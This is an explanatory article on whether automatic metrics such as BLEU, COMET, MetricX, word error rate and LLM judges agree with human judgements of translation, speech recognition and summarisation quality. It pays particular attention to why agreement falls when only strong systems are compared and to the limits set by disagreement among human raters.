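# Do automatic metrics agree with human judgements when ranking strong AI systems?

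## What does it mean for a metric to agree with people?

An automatic metric scores the quality of an AI system's output without a person reading it. Developers of translation, speech recognition, summarisation and chat systems rely on metrics because human reading is slow and expensive. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, note that strong new models now appear every month, too fast for human evaluation to keep up. But there is little reason to trust a score that nobody has checked against human opinion, so researchers also collect human judgements of the same outputs and measure how closely the metric's scores match them. This testing is called meta-evaluation.

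Machine translation has the most regular record of how well metrics agree with people. Every year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT, from when it was a workshop) runs a competition between translation systems, then another between metrics that score the same translations.

A metric can agree closely with human scores across systems of mixed quality and still put the two best systems in the wrong order, and those are usually the ones people want to compare. Knowing what the metrics compute, what the human raters are asked, and how the two sets of scores are compared helps explain how this happens.

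### What metrics compute

Juraska and colleagues illustrate their metric with a Czech sentence. The reference, the human-made answer that a metric compares an output to, reads "It was like having felt a draught from a grave." The machine translation differs only in its American spelling, "draft".

BLEU, a text-overlap metric from 2002, counts the runs of words that the output shares with the reference. Ignoring the full stop, nine of the ten single words match, seven of the nine two-word runs, five of the eight three-word runs and three of the seven four-word runs. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these four fractions, about 0.66, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. A harmless difference in spelling therefore lowers the score by about a third. On a real test set, BLEU pools its counts over all the sentences, which reduces the effect of such differences. The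 metric chrF does much the same with runs of characters, so "draft" still gets credit for the letters it shares with "draught".

Speech recognition has its own standard measure, the word error rate. It counts the edits that would turn the output into the reference and divides them by the length of the reference:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

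The Czech example has one substitution in ten words, so its word error rate is 10%. The character error rate applies the same formula to characters. The example has one substitution and two deletions in 46 characters, including spaces, which gives 6.5%. Lower is better for both rates, so anyone comparing them with human ratings has to flip the sign first.

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) point out in *To Ship or Not to Ship* that these string-based methods have the advantage of showing the exact substrings that affected a score. Their weakness is that the score depends entirely on the reference, so a good translation that uses different words scores like a bad one.

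Trained neural metrics handle synonyms and paraphrase better. COMET-22 converts the source text, the output and the reference into numerical vectors and uses these to predict the score a person would give. Its developers trained it on human ratings from past WMT competitions. MetricX-25, from Google, starts from Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model. Its developers first train it on ratings from 0 to 100, then on a mixture of ratings and scores derived from marked errors. They also add synthetic bad translations, such as fluent text unrelated to the source, because the competition data contain too few of them. But when a neural metric gives a strange score, it is hard to find out why.

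An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score outputs or to choose between them. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report from Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes a fairly elaborate one called TransRubric. The judge receives the source, the translation, the translator's instructions and, optionally, a reference. It lists each problem with its type and severity, then gives a score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a much simpler approach, in which the organisers sent one prompt template to twelve general-purpose models, with no special training or worked examples.

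BLEU, chrF and the error rates need a reference. COMET-22 also uses one, but the related metric COMETKiwi-22 uses only the source. MetricX-25 can work with or without a reference, and LLM judges often work without one. A reference is not always a human translation. The instructions for the score-prediction task at WMT (2026) distinguish references written by human translators, machine output corrected by people, and "pseudo" references generated automatically. A high overlap score against a pseudo reference means only that one machine's wording resembles another's.

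### What people are asked

The easiest question to ask a person is which of two outputs is better. WMT based its official rankings on such comparisons from 2008 to 2016, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers, does the same. These comparisons only put systems in order, so even if system A beats system B every time, both may be excellent or both useless. The order can also mislead when systems face different opponents. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system compared only with the strongest rivals looks worse than it is unless a statistical model corrects for this, and that the model's strength estimates are harder to interpret than a plain average.

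Annotators can instead give each output a numerical rating. In direct assessment, WMT's main method from 2017, an annotator rates each translation from 0 to 100, and the system's score is the average. Kocmi and colleagues used this method at Microsoft, with about 500 sentences per campaign. Their bilingual annotators saw the source text but no reference, so the reference's wording could not influence them. Each annotator rated the same number of sentences from every system, so a harsh annotator lowered all the systems' scores alike. Ratings are quick to collect, but they are noisy and don't identify what was wrong with a translation.

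Error marking starts from the faults. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), as Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it, professional translators highlight every error in a segment (a sentence or short passage), assign it a category such as accuracy, fluency or terminology, and grade its severity. A formula then produces the score:

MQM score = −(5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors)

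Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking against the ability to tell systems apart. A segment too garbled for annotators to identify individual errors gets a flat penalty of 25. In their version, this was also the worst possible score, because annotators marked at most five errors per segment. The later WMT (2025) rules don't cap the penalty, so a long translation with six major errors loses 30 points and scores below an untranslated segment, which loses 25.

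That oddity comes from counting errors, and Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) describe others in *Error Span Annotation*. Doubling the length of a text with two major errors doubles the penalty, although the quality has not changed. In another example, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" uses a verb that means typing something in. This single mistake affects two separate words, so the annotator marks it twice. Their alternative, error span annotation (ESA), keeps the marking but drops the error categories and the scoring formula. Annotators highlight minor and major errors, then score the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. The researchers compared 13 sets of translations, one of them human, which make 78 pairs. ESA put 94.9% of the pairs in the same order as an earlier, high-quality MQM campaign. A new MQM campaign reached the same figure, but it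 required annotators who are scarcer and more expensive.

WMT now uses a contrastive form of ESA, in which the annotator sees three translations side by side but scores each on its own. The scale has written anchors. A score of 85 or more means the text needs little or no proofreading, and a score of 20 or less means it should be translated again from scratch. Annotators can compare the translations, but the meaning of a score does not depend on which other systems competed.

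The remaining kind of judgement is a yes-or-no verdict of acceptability: is this output good enough to use? Such a verdict needs a fixed standard, which no amount of comparing outputs with each other can supply. A new task at WMT (2026) sets one for translations that could go out without further human work. The segment must have a human score of at least 85 and no marked errors. A translation that scores 80 fails, even if every rival scored 40. (Whether a metric that ranks well can also apply a threshold like this is the subject of a later section.)

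Whether a metric agrees with people can depend on which people made the judgements and what they were asked to do. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors, using a scheme called MQM, in English-to-German translations that WMT had already rated in 2020. Three of the ten sets of translations were by humans. One of these ranked last of the ten in WMT's ratings but third under MQM, behind only the other two human sets, so no metric could agree with both groups of annotators about it. Most metrics matched the MQM scores more closely than WMT's own human scores did.

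### Systems and segments

Suppose several systems each translate the same 500 segments. At the system level, a tester averages each system's human scores and its metric scores, then compares the two lists of averages. (BLEU is an exception because its score for a whole test set is not the average of its segment scores.) At the segment level, the tester checks whether the metric gives better individual translations higher scores than worse ones. Recent WMT evaluations do this separately for each source segment and then average over segments. Otherwise, a metric could appear to agree with people just because it gives higher scores to easy sentences, which get better translations than hard ones.

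A metric that agrees well with people at one level may not do so at the other. In the 2025 results of Lavie and colleagues, GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, scored higher than chrF at the system level (0.849 against 0.789) but lower at the segment level (0.489 against 0.554). The two levels use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a level. The ranking can change between levels because errors that fall at random on all systems largely cancel out when averaged over hundreds of segments, while errors that consistently favour one system remain however many segments there are.

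### Three measures of agreement

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how nearly the metric scores lie on a straight line when one plots them against the human scores. Write h for a system's human score, m for its metric score, and h̄ and m̄ for the averages over all systems. Then

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. Because the formula uses distances from the average, a system far from the rest has a large influence on the result. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added one remote point to an otherwise noisy set of scores and got a Pearson correlation of 0.99, while Kendall's tau for the same data was 0.82.

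Kendall's tau, τ, ignores distances. It takes every possible pair of systems and checks whether the metric and the people put the two in the same order. With C for the number of pairs in the same order and D for the number in opposite orders, and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

This also runs from −1 to 1. Pairwise accuracy is the same count in a more readable form:

pairwise accuracy = C / (C + D)

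Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric orders as people do. Without ties, Kendall's τ equals twice this accuracy minus one. Random guessing would score about 50%. Kocmi and colleagues introduced pairwise accuracy for systems in 2021, partly because some metrics use different ranges of scores for different languages, which makes a correlation across languages meaningless. Over 3,344 pairs of systems, COMET agreed with the human order 83.4% of the time and BLEU 74.6%. The drawback is that a pair of nearly equal systems counts as much as a pair that differs greatly. WMT has since moved to soft pairwise accuracy, explained in a later section, which gives partial credit according to how certain each ordering is.

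Ties are rare between whole systems but very common between single outputs, and they become more common as systems improve, since two flawless translations get the same human score. In the 2022 English-to-German data that Deutsch and colleagues examined, people gave equal scores to 53% of the pairs of translations of the same segment, mostly because neither contained an error. Some versions of Kendall's tau discard such pairs. Suppose six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which reproduces every tie but reverses the order of the last two. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which orders the last two correctly but gives different scores to the four equal translations. A tau that discards human ties is 0.78 for the first metric and a perfect 1 for the second. Deutsch and colleagues propose counting a correctly predicted tie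 as a correct answer, which gives the metrics accuracies of 93% and 60%. Since most neural metrics almost never produce exactly equal scores, they also propose a calibration step that treats two metric scores as tied when they differ by less than a small margin. WMT adopted this method as its main segment-level measure.

### Four systems

Here are invented scores for four systems, the human ones on a scale from 0 to 100 and the metric's from 0 to 1.

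| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.86 |
| B | 78 | 0.87 |
| C | 77 | 0.85 |
| D | 60 | 0.70 |

The human average is 73.75 and the metric average is 0.82. Multiplying each system's two differences from those averages gives 0.25 for A, 0.2125 for B, 0.0975 for C and 1.65 for D, which add up to 2.21. The denominator of Pearson's formula is √(256.75 × 0.0194), or about 2.232. So r is 2.21 / 2.232, or 0.99, which would look like very strong agreement in a paper.

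Four systems make six pairs. The metric reverses A and B but orders the other five pairs as people do. Pairwise accuracy is five out of six, or 83%, and tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

Someone who used this metric to choose a system would still choose B, although the people preferred A. Of the six pairs, the metric misorders only A and B, the pair that decides the winner. Neither r nor the accuracy gives that pair extra weight, and it barely affects r because D alone supplies three quarters of the 2.21. Most of the 0.99 reflects the metric scoring D far below the others, a difference most people could see without a metric. The next section examines how much agreement remains when D is removed.

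## Do metrics get worse as systems improve, or do the systems get closer?

Removing system D from the four-system example lowers the Pearson correlation from 0.99 to 0.33, even though the metric's scores for A, B and C stay the same. The human scores of these three systems average 78.33 and their metric scores average 0.86. Multiplying each system's two differences from those averages and adding the products gives 0.01, which is then divided by √(4.667 × 0.0002), or about 0.031. Pairwise accuracy also falls, from five pairs out of six to two out of three.

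Correlations in real competitions can fall in the same way when testers keep only the best systems, and researchers have argued since 2019 about why. Metrics may be worse at judging good output than bad, perhaps because they detect crude errors but miss subtle ones. Or strong systems may be so close in quality that any imperfect metric will often put them in the wrong order. The cause matters because a metric that fails on good output needs replacing, whereas systems that are too close to separate may need a larger test, or may not need separating at all.

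### The best four systems

The dispute began with WMT's 2019 metrics competition. Its organisers ranked the translation systems for each language pair by human score, then removed the weakest step by step until four were left, recalculating each metric's correlation with the human scores as they went. Over all the systems, the leading metrics often had correlations of 0.9 or more. But in seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as they removed the weaker systems, and it was near zero or negative over the last four. In English to German, BLEU's correlation was 0.97 over all 22 systems, below 0.5 over the best ten, and negative over the best four. The organisers concluded that BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems.

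In *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020), researchers at the translation company Unbabel responded by also testing their metrics on the top systems alone.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined the 2019 data and doubted that high translation quality caused the drop in correlation. If it had, the correlation should have fallen in all four language pairs where the best systems came close to human translators. It fell in two of them (German to English and English to German), stayed level in English to Russian, and rose in English to Chinese. It also fell in English to Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

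Dropping the weakest systems raises the average quality of those left, but it also reduces their number, and correlations over a handful of points are very unstable. A metric that scored four systems at random would put them in exactly the right order one time in 24, and in exactly the reverse order just as often. With 18 language pairs and about two dozen metrics, some extreme correlations among the last four systems are bound to occur by chance.

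Mathur and colleagues used a rolling window to keep the number of systems constant. They calculated the correlation over the worst four systems, then moved up the ranking one system at a time until they reached the best four. They did the same with windows of eight. If metrics fail on strong systems, the correlation should decline as the window moves up.

Agreement between metrics and human judgements varied erratically with system quality. In German to English, BLEU and chrF agreed almost perfectly with people about the systems ranked second to fifth, but for the top four the correlation was about −1. These two groups share three systems, so swapping a single system reversed the result. ESIM, a trained neural metric, showed the opposite pattern for the same groups. Larger groups gave steadier correlations, but still no consistent trend with quality.

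None of this shows that metrics rank strong systems well. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few to answer the question with this method. They suggested that the low correlations may depend on how close the systems in a window are. If the human scores in a window don't differ significantly, a metric can match their order only by luck.

### One bad system

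Mathur and colleagues worried more about the high correlations that one very bad system, like D, can produce. They repeatedly drew ten of the 22 English-to-German systems at random. Whenever the draw included one especially bad system, every metric they examined correlated with human judgements at more than 0.97.

Their remedy is to remove such outliers before calculating Pearson's r. With s for a system's human score, the rule is

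MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

z = (s − median(s)) / MAD

and they discard any system whose z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. MAD stands for median absolute deviation. The factor 1.483 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when scores follow a bell curve.

In the four-system example, the median human score is 77.5. The distances from it are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 17.5, with a median of 1.5, so the MAD is about 2.2. D has a z of −7.9 and is removed as an outlier, while A has a z of 1.1 and stays. The ordinary mean and standard deviation would not have identified D as an outlier, because D lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation, which leaves it only 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

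The rule uses only human scores. If a system has an ordinary human score but an unusual metric score, the metric score is probably wrong, and the test should count that error.

In English to Kazakh, removing two outliers from the 11 systems cut BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58. In English to German, removing two from the 22 cut it from 0.97 to 0.81, while ESIM's only fell from 0.99 to 0.93. So the outliers had also made BLEU, which counts matching words, look nearly as good as ESIM, a trained neural network.

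Removing outliers can also raise a metric's correlation with human judgements. In Gujarati to English, most metrics wrongly gave a high score to a poor system, and BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 when that system was removed. Reporting only the second number would hide a serious error, so it makes sense to report both.

### Why a narrow range lowers a correlation

A correlation usually gets weaker when it is measured over only a narrow part of the original range of cases. Statisticians call this range restriction, and a standard formula gives the size of the drop.

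Suppose that a metric's score follows the human score along a straight line, with some scatter around the line. Set the metric's total variance over all systems to 1. The line then accounts for r² of it and the scatter for the remaining 1 − r². Now keep only the strong systems. Let u be the spread (standard deviation) of their human scores divided by the spread over all systems. The line's contribution shrinks to r²u², because variance goes with the square of the spread, but the scatter stays at 1 − r². The squared correlation is the line's share of the new total, and its square root is

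r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose a metric has r = 0.9 and a group of strong systems has a quarter of the original spread, so u = 0.25. The variance explained by the line falls from 0.81 to about 0.05, while the scatter remains 0.19. The correlation therefore falls to the square root of 0.05/0.24, or about 0.46, even though the metric has not changed.

| Spread of human scores that remains | Metric with r = 0.90 overall | Metric with r = 0.97 overall |
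|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Half | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| A tenth | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Pairwise accuracy has the same problem. If the scores are normally distributed, correlations of 0.9 and 0.46 correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 86% and 65%.

The formula assumes that human and metric scores have a linear relation over the whole range, that the tester picked the strong systems by their human scores rather than their metric scores, and that the scatter is as wide among strong systems as among weak ones. The third assumption is the point in dispute. If a metric did get worse on good output, the scatter would be wider among the strong systems, and the correlation would fall further than the formula predicts. The formula is therefore useful as a baseline for a metric that has not deteriorated.

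BLEU's fall in English to German doesn't look extraordinary against this baseline. Range restriction alone could lower the correlation from 0.97 to 0.5 if the best ten systems had about a seventh of the full spread, which is quite possible when one very bad system stretches it. Mathur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 without the outliers, and starting from there, about two fifths of the spread would be enough.

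But the baseline is unreliable for small groups. In the four-system example, A, B and C have about 17% of the original spread, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.76, well above the actual 0.33. D is so far from the others that the best-fitting line has to pass close to it, which leaves nearly all the scatter among the other three, and three points are too few to estimate scatter reliably. The gap therefore doesn't show that the metric is bad at judging strong systems.

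### Sixty versions of one system

To compare more systems, Wu, Cohen and Sennrich (2024) used successive versions of Google Translate in *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems*. They had translated the same 1,371 sentences per language with it every week from May 2018 to March 2024. Versions a week apart barely differed, so they kept roughly one a month. This left 56 to 63 versions for each of 12 language pairs, several times as many systems as a WMT competition offers.

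They had no human scores for these translations, so they assumed that newer versions are better, reasoning that companies commonly test changes on people before releasing them. They counted a metric as right about a pair of versions if it scored the newer one higher. They compared only versions less than a year apart, to avoid easy comparisons between very old and very new ones. Across these pairs, accuracy ranged from 68% for BERTScore and BLEU to 74% for COMET-22.

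Wu and colleagues then moved a window of 36 versions from the oldest to the newest. The accuracy of each of the eight metrics clearly declined in at least seven of the 12 language pairs, and stayed roughly flat or rose in the rest. This supports the 2019 finding as a tendency.

This is weaker evidence that metrics are worse at judging good translations. A fixed window keeps the number of versions constant but not the differences in quality between them. If Google Translate improved quickly at first and slowly later, recent versions would be closer in quality, and a metric's accuracy would fall even if it were no worse at judging them. Accuracy would also fall if some recent updates made no difference or did harm, because the test would then mark correct judgements as wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that newer may not always mean better. The windows also overlap heavily. Even the first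 and last share between nine and 16 versions, so they provide less independent evidence of a trend than the same number of separate windows would.

The English to German results are harder to explain by the systems getting closer in quality. As the window moved forward, the trained metrics became more accurate, while BLEU and chrF became less accurate. All the metrics scored the same versions, so if those versions had only become closer in quality, every metric should have become less accurate. Recent improvements in German seem to be of a kind that trained metrics detect but measures of word or character overlap don't, although the data can't confirm this without human scores.

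### The same argument about summaries

Researchers in automatic summarisation had a very similar dispute. Their standard metric, ROUGE, resembles BLEU. ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order.

Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, noticed that the human judgements used to test summarization metrics came from competitions in 2008 and 2009. Newer systems wrote better summaries than almost any in that data. To get high-scoring examples, Peyrard used a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered summaries and kept those a given metric scored highest. He then selected the ones that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric.

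ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L ordered summaries similarly over the whole range of quality, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71. Tau was 0.53 among the old competition summaries and −0.19 among the high-scoring ones. Peyrard rejected range restriction as the explanation for the disagreement among high-scoring summaries, because they covered 38% of the full range of scores, slightly more than the 35% covered by the old competition summaries.

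Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) replied in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*. They split the scoring range of each document's summaries into three equal parts. On the 2008 and 2009 data, the tau between ROUGE-2 and BERTScore, a metric that compares words by their meaning in context, was 0.66 across all the summaries, but only 0.24 in the bottom third of the range, 0.38 in the middle and 0.33 at the top. Agreement was weaker within every third and weakest for the worst summaries, but it depended far more on how wide the range of scores was than on how high the scores were.

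That seems the better experiment, since it separates two explanations that Peyrard's comparison could not. Peyrard's filter may also have created some of the disagreement he reported. A summary needed to beat the baseline on only one metric, so his collection included summaries that did well on one metric and badly on another, but left out those that did badly on all of them. Leaving those out weakens the correlation between any two metrics and can reverse it. But both studies compare metrics only with each other. Two metrics that agree may both be wrong, and when two disagree, these data don't show which one is closer to human judgement.

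A larger study by the same group, *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020), did include human judgements. It collected summaries of 100 news articles from 25 strong systems, of which 11 were extractive (they copied sentences from the article) and 14 were abstractive (they wrote their own). Crowd workers checked which facts from the reference summary appeared in each system's summary. The researchers then calculated correlations over the best k systems for smaller and smaller k, much as WMT's organisers had done.

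When both types of system were ranked together, the correlations fell as k shrank, and some were negative for small k. Among abstractive systems alone, ROUGE-2 kept a high correlation at every k, while among extractive systems alone, the ROUGE metrics' correlations rose as k shrank. The individual curves deserve little weight, because each group had so few systems that the researchers did not test whether any of these trends was significant. Still, the correlations dropped only when the two types were mixed, which suggests that the metrics may be scoring them differently. ROUGE measures shared wording, which extractive systems produce by copying sentences and abstractive systems by writing new ones.

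Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, calculated correlations with human judgements using only pairs of systems whose automatic scores differed by the small amounts common in practice. Their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation on these pairs was near zero. They chose the pairs for closeness, regardless of whether the systems were good or bad, so the result does not depend on ROUGE being especially weak at judging good summaries. It also means that a small gain in ROUGE was almost no evidence of what people would think.

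### A retest on 2025 translations

Almost all of these tests used systems that are now several years old. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on much stronger translations in *In the Blind*. They needed a metric to help build substitute references for ten language pairs in WMT's 2026 competition that had no human ones. Seven models produced up to 26 translations of each document, and a selector chose among them using metrics that need no reference. Most of the candidates were usable, so the selector needed a metric that could tell good translations from slightly better ones.

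They tested three metrics against WMT's 2025 human judgements of 25,824 translations by 37 systems in seven language pairs. The metrics were MetricX-24, the predecessor of MetricX-25; CometKiwi-XL, a larger relative of COMETKiwi-22; and xCOMET-XL, which belongs to the same family as CometKiwi-XL but also marks errors. For each of 1,409 paragraphs, they picked the translation that people had scored highest, then calculated how well the metric scores of these best translations correlated with the human scores. They also tested the metrics on all the translations.

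| Metric | Correlation among the human-best translations | System-level Kendall's tau, all translations | Segment-level pairwise accuracy, all translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.495 | 0.29 | 58.3% |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.166 | 0.12 | 55.9% |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.071 | 0.17 | 56.6% |

The pairwise accuracies are barely better than guessing, but they cover weak translations as well as strong ones, so they don't show how well metrics rank the best candidates. Kanojia and colleagues concluded that no single choice between two translations was trustworthy and that only differences accumulated over thousands of documents meant much.

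The correlations in the first column need more caution because the set contains only one translation of each paragraph, so they depend partly on which paragraphs are difficult. A selector faces a different problem, because it has to compare translations of the same document.

The figures also appear to pool all seven language pairs, although human scores are not comparable across pairs. Kanojia and colleagues avoided pooling for that reason elsewhere in the same analysis. They report average scores for each language pair, but not the three correlations. The best translations into Icelandic and Estonian had the lowest human averages, 83.4 and 88.9, and also the two worst MetricX averages. Across the seven language pairs, the correlation between average human and metric scores is about 0.82 for MetricX, −0.35 for CometKiwi and −0.44 for xCOMET. Pooling therefore probably inflates MetricX's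 0.495 and lowers the other two figures. Some of MetricX's lead may come from differences between languages, which do not help in choosing between translations into the same language.

Kanojia and colleagues write that restricting the test to high-quality translations lowered all three metrics' correlations with human scores. But MetricX's correlation on those translations was 0.495, higher than the 0.346 it averaged within single language pairs over all the translations. The two figures come from such different calculations that comparing them cannot show whether MetricX gets better or worse as translations improve.

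### Where closeness runs out as an explanation

Range restriction can shrink a positive correlation almost to zero, but under the formula it never makes the correlation negative. The negative values among WMT's top four systems therefore need another cause, and chance is enough to explain them in a single group of four. If a metric consistently scored the worse of the leading systems higher on new texts and with new annotators, chance would no longer be a reasonable explanation, and its scores would have to rise with something that people do not value.

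A fair test of whether metrics get worse as systems improve would compare groups of strong and weak systems with the same number of systems and the same spread of human scores. None of the translation studies above does this. The equal-width bands in the summarisation study come closest and show no problem specific to the top band, but they measure how well metrics agree with each other rather than with human judgements. Metrics may still get somewhat worse on excellent output, by an amount too small to distinguish from the effect of systems being closer in quality.

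There is better evidence that metrics can badly misjudge strong candidates even when they differ widely in quality. WMT's annotators scored the references built by Kanojia and colleagues alongside the systems in the 2026 competition. The selector used to build those references had relied mainly on MetricX. Where it had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reference scored within about two points of six leading systems on the 100-point scale. Where it had kept one by a smaller open model, the reference scored 14 to 17 points below all six on the same segments. The texts in the second group were no harder, judging by Gemini 3.1 Pro's own entry, which averaged 82.8 in one group and 82.5 in the other.

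People easily notice a gap of 14 points. Part of the failure comes from the selection itself, since picking the highest-scoring of up to 26 translations favours those that the metric happens to overrate. But TranslateGemma, one of the open models, also had the best average MetricX score of all seven models across all candidates, not just the winners. People gave the selected translations an average of 54 on documents where the selector chose TranslateGemma, compared with 81 where it chose Gemini.

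## How much agreement is possible when people disagree?

People often disagree about which of two good outputs is better, so no metric can agree with every human judgement. The more evenly people are split, the lower the maximum agreement a metric can reach.

### The ceiling

Suppose a share p of people prefer output A, and the rest prefer output B. A metric that chooses A agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability p, and one that chooses B with probability 1 − p. The best a metric can do is side with the majority:

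highest possible agreement with one person = max(p, 1 − p)

Two randomly chosen people agree if both prefer A or both prefer B:

agreement between two people = p² + (1 − p)²

| Share who prefer A | Metric that always sides with the majority | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

When most people prefer A, the gap between the last two columns is (2p − 1)(1 − p). It is widest, at 12.5 points, when three quarters of people prefer the same output.

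A metric can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge, because it can always choose the translation that most people prefer. Choosing the majority's preference corrects mistakes when the minority have misread something. But if the minority prefer a literal translation to a natural one, they haven't made a mistake, and the metric has only predicted the more common preference.

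How often a metric can match human judgements depends on how often people agree with each other, but also on how their disagreement is spread across pairs of outputs. Suppose two people agree 75% of the time. If opinion is split about 85 to 15 on every pair, a metric could match an individual's judgement about 85% of the time by always picking the majority's choice. If people are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly divided on the rest, no metric can do better than 75%. Telling these cases apart requires several judgements of each pair.

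Researchers often compare a metric with the majority vote of a small panel, which changes the agreement rates. At p = 0.7, the majority of a three-person panel prefers A in 78% of cases, so a metric that always chooses A matches the majority at that rate. A person outside the panel matches the majority 61% of the time. The metric's 78% should be compared with this 61%, because the 58% in the table is the rate of agreement with one person.

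In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automatic judge each scored 168 images. Pairs of people gave the same score 57.6% of the time on average, while the judge matched the four-person consensus 67.9% of the time. The paper also includes a fairer comparison, which measures both the judge and each person against an average of people's scores. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the average of all four people, and each person's scores had a correlation of between 0.59 and 0.66 with the average of the other three. The judge's agreement is still higher, but by a smaller margin, and an average of four people is a slightly steadier target than an average of three.

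### Agreement at different levels of consensus

Speech recognition has unusually detailed data on how a metric's agreement with people changes as those people agree less with each other. For *HATS* (2023), Bañeras Roux, Wottawa and colleagues recruited 143 French speakers. In each of 1,000 comparisons, participants read a correct transcript and two faulty automatic ones, without hearing the audio, and chose the better automatic transcript. Each comparison received at least seven votes. A metric counted as right if it gave the better score to the transcript that most people chose.

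Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) later gave the same comparisons to LLM judges in *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*. GPT-4.1 performed best. The table also includes the strongest version of SemDist, a metric that compares numerical representations of the meaning of whole sentences.

| Metric | Everyone agreed (371 comparisons) | At least 70% agreed (819) | All 1,000 comparisons |
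|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 63% | 53% | 49% |
| Character error rate | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| SemDist | 90% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 85% | 79% |

*A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues, 2026) reports a related analysis of 900 comparisons, in which word error rate agreed with human judgements 62.5% of the time on unanimous items and 53.6% of the time at the 70% agreement level.

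The columns overlap, which hides how steep the decline is. Subtracting each column from the next shows that in the 181 comparisons where fewer than 70% of people agreed, SemDist and GPT-4.1 each matched the majority only about half the time. This may not reflect a flaw in either metric. With seven voters, these are mostly four-to-three splits, and another seven people could easily have produced the opposite majority.

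The HATS vote counts also give a rough ceiling on how often a metric can agree with an individual voter. Two voters agreed about 73% of the time, and a metric that always matched the majority's choice would have agreed with an individual voter about 83% of the time.

Word error rate scores worse than guessing on the full set partly because of ties. It gave both transcripts the same score in 28% of the comparisons, and the researchers counted every tie as a failure. They also deliberately included pairs with equal error rates and other cases they expected to be difficult. If each tie earned half a point, as guessing would on average, word error rate would score about 63% on the full set and 75% on the unanimous comparisons. It would still do worse as consensus fell.

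### Discarding the contested items

Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, built an English counterpart called HATS-en. They drew 1,000 comparisons at random from four systems' transcripts of audiobooks, and 119 annotators judged them. The annotators were unanimous on 48.1% of the comparisons. With three votes per comparison, random choices would have been unanimous on 25%.

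The researchers then kept only the comparisons with a unanimous verdict. On these, word error rate matched the human verdict 75.5% of the time and character error rate 86.3%.

Discarding comparisons decided by a two-to-one vote is reasonable, because such a vote is weak evidence that one transcript is better. But the resulting percentages describe only the clear cases. If both metrics had done no better than guessing on the discarded comparisons, their overall figures would be about 62% and 67%, and the gap between them would shrink from 11 points to five.

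Three people can also all agree on a comparison that isn't clear-cut. If 70% of the population prefers A, three random people will all make the same choice 37% of the time, compared with 8% for seven people. The HATS-en filter therefore lets through more contested comparisons than the HATS filter. Because of this and the different ways of choosing the comparisons, the two sets of results cannot show whether word error rate works better in English than in French.

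Liu and Okatani (2019), in *Evaluating Artificial Systems for Pairwise Ranking Tasks Sensitive to Individual Differences*, had five people compare pairs of images for qualities such as glossiness. When all five agreed about a test pair, Liu and Okatani asked ten more people and recorded how confident each one was. They also kept the pairs that divided people. Sometimes people disagreed because they confidently perceived the images differently, and sometimes because they could hardly see a difference. Both kinds of disagreement are informative if the aim is to predict what people perceive.

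Discarding contested items can also hide differences between good metrics. GPT-4.1 led SemDist by four points on the unanimous HATS comparisons, and by about ten on those where at least 70% of voters, but not all, agreed. In HATS-en, the best version of SemDist did slightly better than character error rate. If the two metrics were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 24% of the time on the unanimous comparisons, but only 5% on the full set.

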